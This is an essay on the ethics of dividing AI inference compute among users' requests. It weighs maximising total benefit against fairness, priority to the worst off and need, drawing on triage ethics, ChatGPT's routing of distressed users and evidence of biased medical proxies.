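In mathematics and programming, Damani and colleagues let a request receive no compute, in which case the user would get a stock reply such as "I don't know". Every chat request got at least one attempt. One of their diagrams gives "Prove the Riemann hypothesis" a budget of zero. That budget was sensible for the models in the diagram, but Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. A request is hopeless only for a particular model and budget, so a provider that gives up on some kind of request needs to keep checking whether it still should.

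*Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025) describes methods that learn how hard requests are while answering them, without a trained predictor. In each round, the basic method makes one more attempt at every request that doesn't yet have an answer with a high enough score. On 500 math problems, this raised the share that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved by up to 11.1 percentage points over an equal split of compute, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. When the system had to pick one answer to submit, the same model gained only 1.4 points.

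The basic method does badly when many requests are beyond the model, because it keeps trying them. Zuo and Zhu therefore tested a version that favours requests whose answers so far differ from one another. On problems that a small model had failed 16 times, this version spent more on those the model could eventually solve than on those it still failed after 500 attempts. It works because hopeless problems tended to produce incomplete or badly formatted answers, which look alike. (Answers in Thai that run into a token limit are also incomplete, so the same signal could make a solvable request look hopeless.)

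Bae (2026) shows in *Give Up to Get More* that the best allocation of compute peaks at intermediate difficulty. After k attempts, the next one adds most for requests whose success probability is 1/(k + 1), and it adds little for requests that are nearly certain to succeed or nearly certain to fail. Researchers are therefore only half right when they summarise the aim as giving harder requests more, as they often do, including in the description of *DIPA*, a method presented at the ICML conference in 2026. Of the 221 papers on dividing compute that Bae surveyed, at least 13 give the hardest inputs the most attempts, with no reduction for hopeless ones. The best rule of this kind achieved 74% of the possible improvement over an equal split on mathematics problems that a model solved about half the time, but none of it on problems that a much weaker model solved about 1% of the time.

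Bae also points out that when the provider has a reliable checker but no way to tell requests apart, the best policy is to take turns among the unsolved requests. Efficiency can therefore justify treating people differently in advance only if the provider knows something about their requests.

### Triage

Medics at a disaster or on a battlefield face the same choice with higher stakes. Many triage systems sort casualties into four groups. "Immediate" patients will probably survive if treated quickly and die if not. "Delayed" patients can wait, and "minor" ones can often walk. "Expectant" patients have injuries so severe that the available staff and supplies are unlikely to save them. Medics pass over the expectant group at first, except to relieve pain, because they could save several other patients in the hour they might spend on one of these.

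Health economists use the term *capacity to benefit* for how much treatment would improve someone's health, which is different from how ill the person is. The expectant patient, who is unlikely to survive even with treatment, is the most ill but may have almost no capacity to benefit. Someone with a sprained ankle also has little, because the ankle will heal anyway. Routing between models fits this pattern closely, because the large model adds nothing on questions that the small one already gets right or that both get wrong.

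The comparison with triage partly supports the maximising rule. If people accept that a medic may walk past someone who is dying, it is hard to insist that a provider must keep using compute on a mathematics problem its model can't solve. But triage is for emergencies. Medics reassess the patients they expected to die when more help arrives, and a new disaster has different victims. A provider's compute shortage continues from day to day, depends partly on how many machines it chooses to buy, and may affect the same people every time.

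### The argument for the largest total

The argument for maximising needs four premises:

1. A correct answer benefits the person who asked, and equal benefits matter equally, whoever receives them.
2. The quality measure q is a good enough measure of that benefit.
3. Benefits to different people add up, so a larger total is a better outcome.
4. A provider should bring about the best outcome that its compute allows.

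It follows that the provider should maximise the sum of the qᵢ(bᵢ).

People who think benefits matter more when they go to the worse off reject the first premise. The second premise is false, because a correct answer about a drug dose matters more than a correct answer to a quiz question. The provider can correct for this by multiplying each q by a weight for what is at stake. If Carla's question matters three times as much as the others, the greedy method splits the six attempts 1, 2 and 3 instead of 2, 3 and 1. The weights are hard to find, since the provider rarely knows why someone is asking.

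The fourth premise seems to suit a public hospital better than a company that has sold a service to each of its customers. The company may owe those customers an effort even when that effort would do more good elsewhere. Philosophers have criticized the third premise the most.

### Can one person's loss be outweighed by many small gains?

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines having a supply of a life-saving drug. One person needs all of it, and five others need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance, and would do the same if the group were fifty instead of five. In his argument, the one person responds to the claim that five deaths are worse than one by asking, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, just as the one person would, and nobody would lose five. Likewise, many people's mild headaches don't add up to a migraine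 for anyone.

He also argues from what people may do for themselves. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, sets out that argument with two strangers: X, who will lose his life, and Y, who will lose an arm. If Y could choose which loss to prevent, he would be permitted to save his own arm. An outsider's duty must be the same as Y's, so the outsider can't be obliged to save X's life. The second premise is the weak one, because Y would be giving up his own arm and the outsider would be giving up nothing, which seems a good reason to ask more of the outsider. A provider choosing between users is in the outsider's position.

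Taurek's objection to adding up different people's losses can still apply to the greedy method over several steps, even though each step only compares one person's gain with another's and picks the larger. Moving from the maximising split of 2, 3 and 1 to a split of 1, 2 and 3 would raise Carla's chance by 17.1 points and lower Ana's by 16 and Ben's by 14.4. Carla therefore loses more from the maximising split than either Ana or Ben would lose from the alternative. The maximising split comes out ahead only because Ana's and Ben's losses add up to 30.4 points.

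T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory around complaints like Carla's. In his version of *contractualism*, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it could reasonably be rejected by somebody, and only the reasons of individuals count. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006) quotes his best-known example, from *What We Owe to Each Other*. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station, receiving extremely painful shocks, and rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint that comes close to his. Bertram doubted that most people would agree.

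Even people who agree with Scanlon about Jones can often accept adding up users' complaints when dividing compute. Most failed answers are more like missing fifteen minutes of football than like suffering electric shocks, and when all the complaints are small, it seems reasonable to favor the larger group. The objection to adding them up is strong when a hard request is also serious, such as a question about symptoms that a doctor has failed to explain.

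It also has force when small losses fall repeatedly on the same person. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, argues that we should judge principles by their general effects on each person's life, and that repeated effects on one person add up within that person's complaint. In an example he takes from Parfit, a single act of pollution shortens lives by less than a minute, but many such acts seriously harm each victim. Similarly, a user has little reason to object to one weak answer, but a stronger reason to object to a policy that gives them weak answers for years. A provider that evaluates its allocation request by request will not notice this accumulated loss.

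### Claims and lotteries

The philosopher John Broome agrees that more benefit is better but treats fairness as a separate consideration. As Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, Broome's theory concerns *claims*, which are reasons to give people goods they are owed, such as the attention parents owe their children. Claims should be satisfied, and they should be satisfied in proportion to their strength, but only the second requirement is a matter of fairness. A provider that gave nobody an answer would therefore be perfectly fair but useless. This is why Broome weighs fairness against benefit and accepts that people should sometimes act unfairly.

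When two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, Broome recommends a lottery. This is less fair than equal shares, because one person goes without, but it gives both the same chance. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) notes that when claims differ in strength, Broome calls for a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims get better chances. Critics have objected that nobody can calculate the right weights. A provider would have the same trouble deciding, for instance, how much stronger a paying subscriber's claim is than a free user's.

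With five attempts to divide, Ana and Ben have two each, and the last would add 0.144 expected correct answers if it went to Ben or 0.1 if it went to Carla. The maximising rule always gives it to Ben. Tossing a coin for it would lower the expected total from 1.744 to 1.722, a loss of about one correct answer in 80. That is a small loss for giving Carla some chance of an attempt, and one could argue that she should simply get it, since Ben has already had two. The loss would be larger if her request had no chance of success. Compute is also easier to share than a transplant organ, and over a month of requests, a lottery would give each person close to a proportional share.

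It is harder to decide what people have a claim to. Piller raises this problem with scarce medical treatment. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have a stronger claim than the old, but if the claim is to medical attention, age makes no difference. If Ana, Ben and Carla have equal claims to compute, each should get two attempts. If they have equal claims to a correct answer, the provider should equalise their chances, using a lottery for the leftover attempts. It would then spend an average of about 4.6 of the six attempts on Carla, and all three would have a chance of about 38%. The expected number of correct answers would fall from 1.844 to 1.14. Outcome parity has the same problem, and under Broome's theory one could say that this kind of fairness sacrifices too much.

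### Does everyone gain in expectation?

A defender of maximising can try to meet these objections without adding up benefits across people, using an argument from Taurek himself. In his example, a volcano threatens an island, and the captain of a Coast Guard ship can sail first to a large group in the north or to a small group in the south. Taurek allows that the captain may have a duty to go north, because the ship belongs to all the islanders and they could have agreed beforehand to use it to save as many as possible. If nobody knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, that policy gives each of them the best chance of rescue.

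The argument works for compute if each person's requests vary enough. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each send an equal mix of easy, medium and hard requests, with the same success probabilities as before. Under the maximising rule, each gets correct answers to 61.5% of their requests on average, compared with 59.7% under an equal split. Carla does worse on her hard requests than she would under an equal split, but she gains more on her medium ones.

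People don't need identical mixtures for this to hold. Compared with the equal split, maximising adds 14.4 points to a medium request, takes 9 from a hard one and leaves an easy one unchanged. If a share m of someone's requests are medium and a share h are hard, that person gains whenever

0.144 × m > 0.09 × h,

that is, whenever h is less than 1.6 times m. (This assumes that the overall mixture of requests, and so the allocation, stays the same.) But a person who sends only hard requests drops from 19% to 10% and never makes up the loss.

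Taurek saw this limit too. If most of the islanders live permanently in the north, the southerners know in advance that the ship will always go to the others first. They get less protection for an equal contribution, and they have no reason to regard the policy as giving equal weight to their interests. Nobody was ever in a position to agree to the policy before birth, when not knowing where they would live might have given everyone a reason to accept it. Likewise, an AI provider has to convince users who already know which language they speak.

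The evidence is mixed on whether a provider that maximised correct answers would give more compute to speakers of low-resource languages. In OpenAI's exam results, extra reasoning helped the larger model about 2.4 times as much in Yoruba as in Spanish, so such a provider would favour Yoruba unless the extra reasoning took more than 2.4 times as much compute there. In Goyal and Ray's tests, however, raising the limit for Thai beyond 1,024 tokens added almost nothing, so the provider would give those tokens to other users.

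The savings may also be largest where the argument from expected gain is weakest. Damani and colleagues ran a second chat test on an artificially varied set of requests, half of them those whose repeated attempts varied most in quality and half those whose attempts varied least. The saving rose from 0–10% to 25–40%. Everyone can share in the saving if that variety occurs within each user's requests, but if it occurs between users, the saving leaves some of them worse off. Damani and colleagues, Zuo and Zhu, and Bae all report results by request or by problem, so their figures don't show which is more common. A provider could find out by using its own records to compare the answers each account gets under the maximising rule with those it would get from an equal split.

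Taurek suggests that the southerners might bargain for more equal use of the ship, a smaller contribution, or some compensating benefit. A provider could offer similar terms to people whose requests are nearly always hard, such as a guaranteed attempt or a lower price. Unlike the islanders, who can't move the south of the island closer to the port, a provider may also be able to make hard requests easier. Carla's request is hard for a particular model, and if that is because of the language she writes in, the provider can train the model better in that language.

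## Need, urgency and priority to the worst off

The argument for maximizing total benefit assumes that a benefit matters equally whoever receives it. Emergency departments instead treat the sickest patients first, and many people would want an AI provider to do something similar for a user in trouble. But people can be in trouble in several ways, which call for different uses of compute.

### Urgency, severity, need and a bad life

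*Urgency* is how soon harm will come without help, and *severity* is how bad the harm would be. A parent whose toddler has just swallowed a button battery has an urgent and severe problem. A tenant who faces an eviction hearing next month has a severe problem that isn't urgent yet. A traveller who can't find the right platform two minutes before the train leaves has an urgent problem, but missing the train would do little harm.

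*Need* is what someone requires to avoid serious harm, so it depends on the remedy as well as the problem. The parent needs one correct instruction, to go to hospital at once, while the tenant may need pages of careful reasoning about housing law. Someone can also be *badly off over a whole life*, after decades of poverty or illness, without having an urgent or severe problem today.

Need, urgency and being worst off are all different from difficulty, which routers try to estimate. Most models can answer the parent's question, while a chess problem may be too hard for all of them and matter very little. Urgency can be a reason to use less compute, since longer reasoning delays the answer.

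### Eight principles from medicine

Medical ethics has a longer list of grounds for putting one person before another. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, assess eight simple principles for dividing resources such as organs, vaccines and intensive-care beds. The table gives their verdict on each principle and its nearest equivalent for compute.

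| Principle | Verdict for scarce treatment | Nearest equivalent for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Include | A random draw for leftover attempts |
| First come, first served | Exclude | A queue at busy times |
| Sickest first | Exclude | Urgent or severe requests first |
| Youngest first | Include | More for users who have had the least good service so far |
| Most lives saved | Include | The most people helped |
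| Best prognosis | Include | The largest gain per request |
| Usefulness to others | Include in some public health emergencies | Priority for a rescue service during a flood |
| Reciprocity | Include only for irreplaceable people who have suffered serious losses | Hardly any |

Persad and colleagues call a principle *insufficient* if it ignores something that matters, and *flawed* if it lets something irrelevant influence the decision. A good system can combine insufficient principles but can't include a flawed one. Their proposal, the complete lives system, combines five of the eight principles and gives priority to younger people who haven't yet lived a full life.

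Both of the principles they exclude seem better suited to compute than to organs. They reject first come, first served because it favours people who are well off, hear about a treatment early, travel quickly and can queue without worrying about work or child care. Few of these advantages affect whose request reaches a provider first in a busy second. A queue favours automated software, which can send thousands of requests while a person types one, but a limit per account would fix much of this problem.

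Persad and colleagues object to treating the sickest first mainly because it assumes the shortage is temporary. A surgeon who gives a liver to today's sickest patient passes over a healthier one whose liver is slowly failing and who may be worse off later. With compute, the same machines are free again moments later, so a person whose request waits behind an urgent one normally loses a little time rather than their only chance. This supports answering urgent requests first, but not using more compute on each of them, because no one else can then use that compute. Persad and colleagues also object that the principle ignores how little a treatment may achieve, and this objection applies fully to compute.

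Compute is also easier to share than a liver. Persad and colleagues point out that equal treatment in allocating livers can only mean equal chances of getting one. A provider can also buy or rent more compute, whereas a hospital that runs out of livers or staffed intensive-care beds cannot simply get another that night.

They warn that clinical facts alone cannot settle who should be treated first, although people sometimes speak of "medical need" as if they could. A doctor who acts on those facts is also judging what matters. An engineer who decides that a router should respond to difficulty or risk makes the same kind of judgment.

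### Problems without agreed answers

If no single principle is enough, someone has to decide how much weight to give each one. In 1994, the philosopher Norman Daniels listed four "unsolved rationing problems", one of which is when to leave such decisions to a democratic process. A later paper by Daniels, in *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*, restates the problems of priorities, aggregation, and best outcomes versus fair chances.

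The priorities problem is how much priority to give the worst-off patients. One extreme is *maximin*, short for "maximise the minimum", which always helps the worst off first. The other is producing the greatest total benefit, whoever gets it. When Daniels and others informally polled students and health professionals, only very small minorities held either extreme. Most would give up some total benefit to help the worst off, but they disagreed about how much. The problem is just as hard for compute, because it arises whether or not the good can be divided.

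The aggregation problem is deciding when many small benefits should outweigh a large one. In 1990 a health commission in Oregon published a ranking of treatments by cost and benefit that placed capping a tooth above removing an appendix. An appendectomy cost about $4,000, enough to cap a great many teeth. A provider that counts only average satisfaction could make the same mistake by weakening its checks on medical answers to make everyone's replies half a second faster. Daniels reports the philosopher Frances Kamm's suggestion that some benefits are too minor to count at all against a serious loss, and saving half a second may be one of them.

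The remaining problem is how to weigh the best outcome against fair chances. Alice and Betty will each die within a week without a heart transplant, and only one heart is available. With it, Alice would live for 2 years and Betty for 20. Giving Betty the heart produces the best outcome, but Alice can ask why she should give up her only chance. The problem is much milder when a provider divides compute between requests, because both can have some. It returns when the provider decides which languages to improve in its next round of training, because such projects are large and the budget may cover only some of them. Daniels describes a health system that can afford only one of two treatments and picks the more effective one. He argues that if the other treatment is for a disease that mostly affects people who already have a disability, the choice discriminates against them. A provider that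 always trained for the languages where each dollar adds most could do something similar to people who are already badly served.

### Priority, maximin and having enough

In his lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit named the *priority view*. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how well off other people are. Parfit compared people who are badly off to people high up a mountain, who find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

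In the notation used earlier, where qᵢ(bᵢ) is the chance that request i succeeds with bᵢ attempts, one way to apply the view is to

maximise g(q₁(b₁)) + g(q₂(b₂)) + … + g(qₙ(bₙ)),

where g rises more and more slowly, so that a gain counts for more when it starts from a lower level. The logarithm is a common choice for g. It makes every doubling count equally, whether from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%.

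In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Carla share six attempts, and their requests succeed with probability 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 per attempt. Each must get at least one attempt, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Each of the other three goes to the person whose chance of success it multiplies the most. Carla's second attempt multiplies her chance by 1.9, Ben's second multiplies his by 1.6, and Carla's third multiplies hers by 1.43. Ana's second would multiply hers by only 1.2. Ana therefore gets one attempt, Ben two and Carla three.

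Maximin gives each spare attempt to whoever has the lowest chance. This is always Carla, because even with four attempts her chance is below Ben's 40%.

| Rule | Attempts | Ana | Ben | Carla | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 2, 3, 1 | 0.96 | 0.784 | 0.10 | 1.844 |
| Two attempts each | 2, 2, 2 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 1.79 |
| Sum of logarithms | 1, 2, 3 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.271 | 1.711 |
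| Maximin | 1, 1, 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.344 | 1.544 |

Compared with the largest total, the logarithm gives up about 7% of the correct answers and maximin about 16%.

These calculations assume that having a low chance of a correct answer is a way of being badly off, which is debatable. Each person ends up either with a correct answer or without one. If the priority view applies to these results, and the three people are otherwise equally well off, every correct answer raises someone from the same low level to the same higher one. The gains then count equally, and the priority view recommends 2, 3 and 1, as plain maximising does. Philosophers disagree about whether to give the extra weight to people's chances or to their results. A provider that chose results would need to know something else about Ana, Ben and Carla before it could favour any of them.

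Harry Frankfurt thought that what matters is whether people have enough, a view called *sufficiency*. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), he imagines forty units of some resource and ten people who each need five units to survive. If the units were divided equally, each person would get four and all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. Compute has similar thresholds, as the unfinished Thai answers showed.

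Sufficiency leads naturally to a *floor*, a minimum level of quality or protection guaranteed to every request. A floor of two attempts each uses all six attempts and produces the equal split. A floor of one changes nothing when there are six attempts, because the division with the largest expected total already gives everyone at least one. With five attempts, a floor of one gives Carla the attempt that would otherwise go to Ben, which lowers the expected number of correct answers by about 0.04.

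A floor on results is much harder to guarantee than a floor on compute. If "enough" means a 50% chance of a correct answer, Ana needs one attempt, Ben two and Carla seven. Even all six available attempts wouldn't bring Carla to 50%, and a provider that only counted how many people had enough would have no reason to give her the three left after Ana and Ben have theirs. A provider can guarantee a floor on compute, but two attempts give Carla only a 19% chance. Floors work best where a small amount of compute reliably provides most of the benefit. A first safety check that takes little compute and runs on every request comes close to that, at least in the languages the checker handles well.

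### Is the worst off a request, a user or a group?

So far Carla has counted as the worst off because her request has the lowest chance of success. Suppose her request is the chess problem and Ana's is the question about the battery. Maximin then gives Carla four attempts and Ana one, leaving Ana with a 20% chance of a wrong answer in a medical emergency. If a correct answer for Ana matters five times as much as one for Ben or Carla, maximising the weighted total gives Ana three attempts, Ben three and Carla none.

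Who counts as worst off can change again when we compare users instead of single requests. Suppose nine in ten of Carla's requests over a month are as easy as Ana's, while all of Ben's are of medium difficulty. With one attempt at each request, Carla gets correct answers 73% of the time and Ben 40%. Ben is the worst-off user, even though Carla sent the request with the worst prospects.

A month of good or bad answers is also a very small part of a life. Persad and colleagues note that some people define the worst off as those who lack important goods now, and others as those who have lacked them throughout their lives. The priority view seems most plausible when applied to whole lives, but a provider knows little about those. It could try to infer poverty or illness from private conversations, but many users would mind that more than a mediocre answer. Even with perfect knowledge, the priority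 view only gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, so the size of the benefit still matters. A poor person's crossword clue would come before a rich person's question about chemotherapy only if that weight were enormous.

A provider can tell which group a user belongs to more easily than how well the user's life is going, but group averages hide large differences between members. Yoruba speakers get worse answers than Spanish speakers on average, yet a Yoruba-speaking surgeon may be better off than most people who write in Spanish, and extra compute for every Yoruba request would help the surgeon too. Language is therefore a crude guide to who is worst off when the provider divides compute among individual requests. It is a much better guide for training, because better training in Yoruba helps everyone who writes in it and the provider has to choose between languages anyway.

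### ChatGPT and people in distress

OpenAI tried allocating compute by need. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced on 2 September that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations to a reasoning model, such as GPT-5-thinking, when it detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the person had selected. OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism* linked the plan to several deaths, including that of a 16-year-old in California whose parents had sued the company. It added that nobody yet knew whether the routing would help.

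By the end of the month, the system covered more than acute distress. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". Switching happened message by message and was temporary.

OpenAI then removed the extra reasoning. In its *Model Release Notes* for 3 October, the company said it had trained GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, to recognise and respond to distress, and that Instant now did "just as well" as GPT-5 Thinking on such questions. If someone in distress had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting, ChatGPT would now use Instant because it replied sooner. These users still got special treatment, but through the model's training rather than through more compute for their requests.

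OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version of Instant with the one from August. These are the percentages of answers that a grading model judged to be within OpenAI's policies:

| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3 | 92.6 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7 | 97.6 |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4 | 93.3 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5 | 89.0 |

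Most of the gain is in the areas where the August model was weakest, and training a fast model was enough to produce it. The gain should be discounted somewhat. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores were bound to be low, and it judged the responses by its own policy.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) adds the opinions of psychiatrists and psychologists, who reviewed more than 1,800 answers. They found 39–52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable 71–77% of the time. OpenAI also estimated that unsatisfactory answers in real use had fallen by 65–80%.

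This is fairly good evidence that Instant improved. But neither publication compares Instant with GPT-5 Thinking, so they don't show that it had caught up, which was OpenAI's reason for changing the routing. OpenAI did publish such a comparison for a later model. In December 2025 it ended automatic switching for free and Go users, and according to The Decoder, the forwarding of distressed users ended too. OpenAI justified this with results in which GPT-5.2 Instant matched or beat the reasoning models on most safety tests, including those on mental health.

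The default models have not improved steadily since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests in which a simulated user tries to draw out a bad answer over a long conversation. On self-harm, 96.7% of the previous default model's messages stayed within policy. The figure fell to 90.1% for Sol, which paying subscribers received in August 2026, and to 91.1% for Luna, which free users received. OpenAI saw no such decline when it tried Sol with real users, and said it would look into the difference.

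Free users were therefore protected at least as well as subscribers on this test, despite having the smaller model. Model size seems to matter more in voice conversations. OpenAI scored its larger voice model at 0.90 on mental health and the mini version at 0.84. Since September 2026, Go subscribers have had the mini version and Plus subscribers the larger one.

As of December 2026, ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety, but OpenAI's public notes don't make clear whether distress triggers a switch. The company still spends compute on detecting danger. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes *safety summaries*, short notes in which a model trained for safety reasoning records earlier warning signs. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations if a serious concern arises. In OpenAI's tests, the summaries and related training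 improved safe responses on the default model by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm that unfolded over several conversations.

Outside tests are less reassuring. In *AI safety gaps*, Fried and Mills (2026) describe a study in which the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The leading models encouraged suicide or reinforced delusions less often than earlier versions had. But most models were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress was apparent. A longer answer or a larger model might not help in these cases if the model doesn't connect the task with the user's state.

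Human reviewers' time is far scarcer than compute. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that a small team reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others, and can refer imminent threats to the police. At the time, the company did not refer self-harm cases, to protect users' privacy. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says that the company may also alert parents when its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm.

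In October 2026, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that its testers had talked explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and that no alert had arrived. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the software or the reviewers missed these conversations. A reviewer can read only one conversation at a time and takes a while to train, so the medical principles apply to human review almost unchanged.

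### Objections to spending by need

Many paying users did not want the special treatment. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* described their anger at losing their chosen model whenever a topic became emotionally or legally sensitive. They object that overriding an adult's choice for that adult's own good is paternalistic. Some also complained, separately, that the switching was hidden.

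The usual reply is that someone in acute danger may not be able to judge what would help, and that a switch lasting one message takes very little away. This is a good reply for a person who is planning suicide, but a poor one for someone who wants to talk about a dead parent with the model they are used to, because grief, though emotional, doesn't normally destroy a person's judgment. The defence therefore became weaker as OpenAI widened the category. A provider can also avoid much of the problem by adding help without replacing the chosen model, for example by running an extra check on its answer.

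Another objection is that the worst off could absorb unlimited compute and hardly benefit. Add a fourth person, Dan, whose request succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and keep the budget at six attempts. Under maximin, Dan gets three attempts, which raises his chance to 0.3%, and the expected number of correct answers falls to about 1.30. Under the logarithm, he gets two, because doubling 0.1% counts as much as doubling 40%, and the expected number is about 1.39. Without any priority, Dan would get no attempts, and the expected number of correct answers for the other three would total 1.844.

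This is a serious problem for both formulas, but the priority view doesn't require either. A provider can give Dan's interests a large but limited weight. Even if an answer for him counted a hundred times as much as one for Ben, each of his attempts would add only 0.1 to the weighted total, less than the 0.144 added by Ben's third attempt.

Messages showing distress are also rare, which limits the extra compute they would need. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts, 0.01% signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.03% signs of heightened emotional attachment. If the provider spent ten times the usual compute on each of these messages and the usual amount on all others, total compute for answers would rise by less than 1%. Most of the extra compute, however, would go to false alarms. If a detector caught 90% of these messages but also flagged 1%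 of ordinary ones, the increase would be nearly 10%, and more than nine in ten of the flagged messages would come from people who showed none of these signs. These false alarms also strengthen the complaint about paternalism.

Parfit raised the last objection, *levelling down*, against people who value equality for its own sake. If a provider handled crises worse in Yoruba than in English, it could close the gap by making its English answers worse. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that this would be an improvement in at least one respect, although it would help nobody. The priority view avoids this conclusion because it counts only benefits to people.

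Maximin and floors give less protection to people who are better off. Under maximin, Ana's chance could fall from 0.8 to 0.5 without the allocation counting as worse, since Carla's 0.344 would still be the minimum. The standard fix is to compare the next-worst-off person whenever the minimum is tied, and so on upwards. A floor has the same problem, because a provider could cut everyone's service to the guaranteed level and still keep its promise.

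Losses to the better off are not levelling down when they benefit the worse off. Between August and October 2025, GPT-5 Instant's accuracy on short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%, and its rate of wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI doesn't say whether the training on distress caused this. If it did, many people got slightly less reliable answers to factual questions so that a few people in crisis could get much better answers. On the priority view, that would be a good exchange.

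## When the measure of need is wrong

A provider that has chosen a principle, such as helping people in danger first or spending compute where it helps most, still has to work out which requests qualify. It can't observe need or benefit directly, so it relies on proxies, such as a model's confidence in its own answer. Every proxy is sometimes wrong. Errors that fall evenly across groups mostly waste compute, but when they fall more heavily on one group, that group gets less than it should under the principle, even if the provider means well and applies the same rule to everyone.

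The clearest evidence of this comes from medicine, where researchers have been able to compare the proxy with patients' actual health.

### Past spending as a sign of illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to pick the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th.

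At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. To measure the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. These swaps raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

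The software predicted each patient's medical costs without using race, and it was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of cost would understate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues point to several likely reasons for the lower costs, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

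Statisticians call a score R *calibrated* across two groups for an outcome Y if

E[Y | R, group 1] = E[Y | R, group 2],

that is, if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. The score was roughly calibrated for cost and badly calibrated for illness, so an audit that looked only at cost would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers also trained new predictors on the same data, changing only what each one had to predict. Among the patients with the highest predicted costs, 14.1% were Black. Among those with the highest predicted number of active chronic illnesses, 26.7% were. Doctors, who could overrule the software, corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who actually joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails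 to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the problem in data on more than 3.5 million patients. Working with the researchers, it then cut the bias by 86% by predicting a mixture of cost and illness. (Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%.)

The programmes are for people whom extra care would help, and illness is itself only a proxy for that. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients benefit most. That may be roughly true of these programmes, but it isn't true everywhere. Medics in triage, for example, pass over dying patients whom treatment is unlikely to save. Measuring need by illness instead of cost fixes one error but leaves this assumption untested.

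A provider could make the same mistake with its own usage records. OpenAI trained the GPT-5 router partly on how often people switched models by hand. Someone who doesn't know that a stronger model exists, or who has given up on getting good answers in Yoruba, never switches, and so looks like a satisfied customer in the training data. It is unclear whether this affected the router. Past use of a service, whether a chatbot or a hospital, is a poor sign of need when some people have had worse access to it.

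### A score for rationing intensive care

Another case concerns the principle of saving the patients with the best prospects. When intensive care units run out of beds or ventilators, many American states' emergency plans rank patients by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). A patient gets 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, and a higher total means a higher expected risk of death and a lower priority.

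Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, tested the score on 111,885 intensive care admissions at 118 hospitals. They applied three influential triage systems, which give top priority to patients who score below 6, 8 or 9. The strictest system put 66.9% of Black patients' admissions and 68.0% of White patients' in the top group. In that group, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients, and Black patients' odds of dying were 35% lower than those of White patients in the same hospital. The score was overestimating the risk to Black patients. An audit that only compared the share of each race given top priority would have missed this, because the shares were nearly equal.

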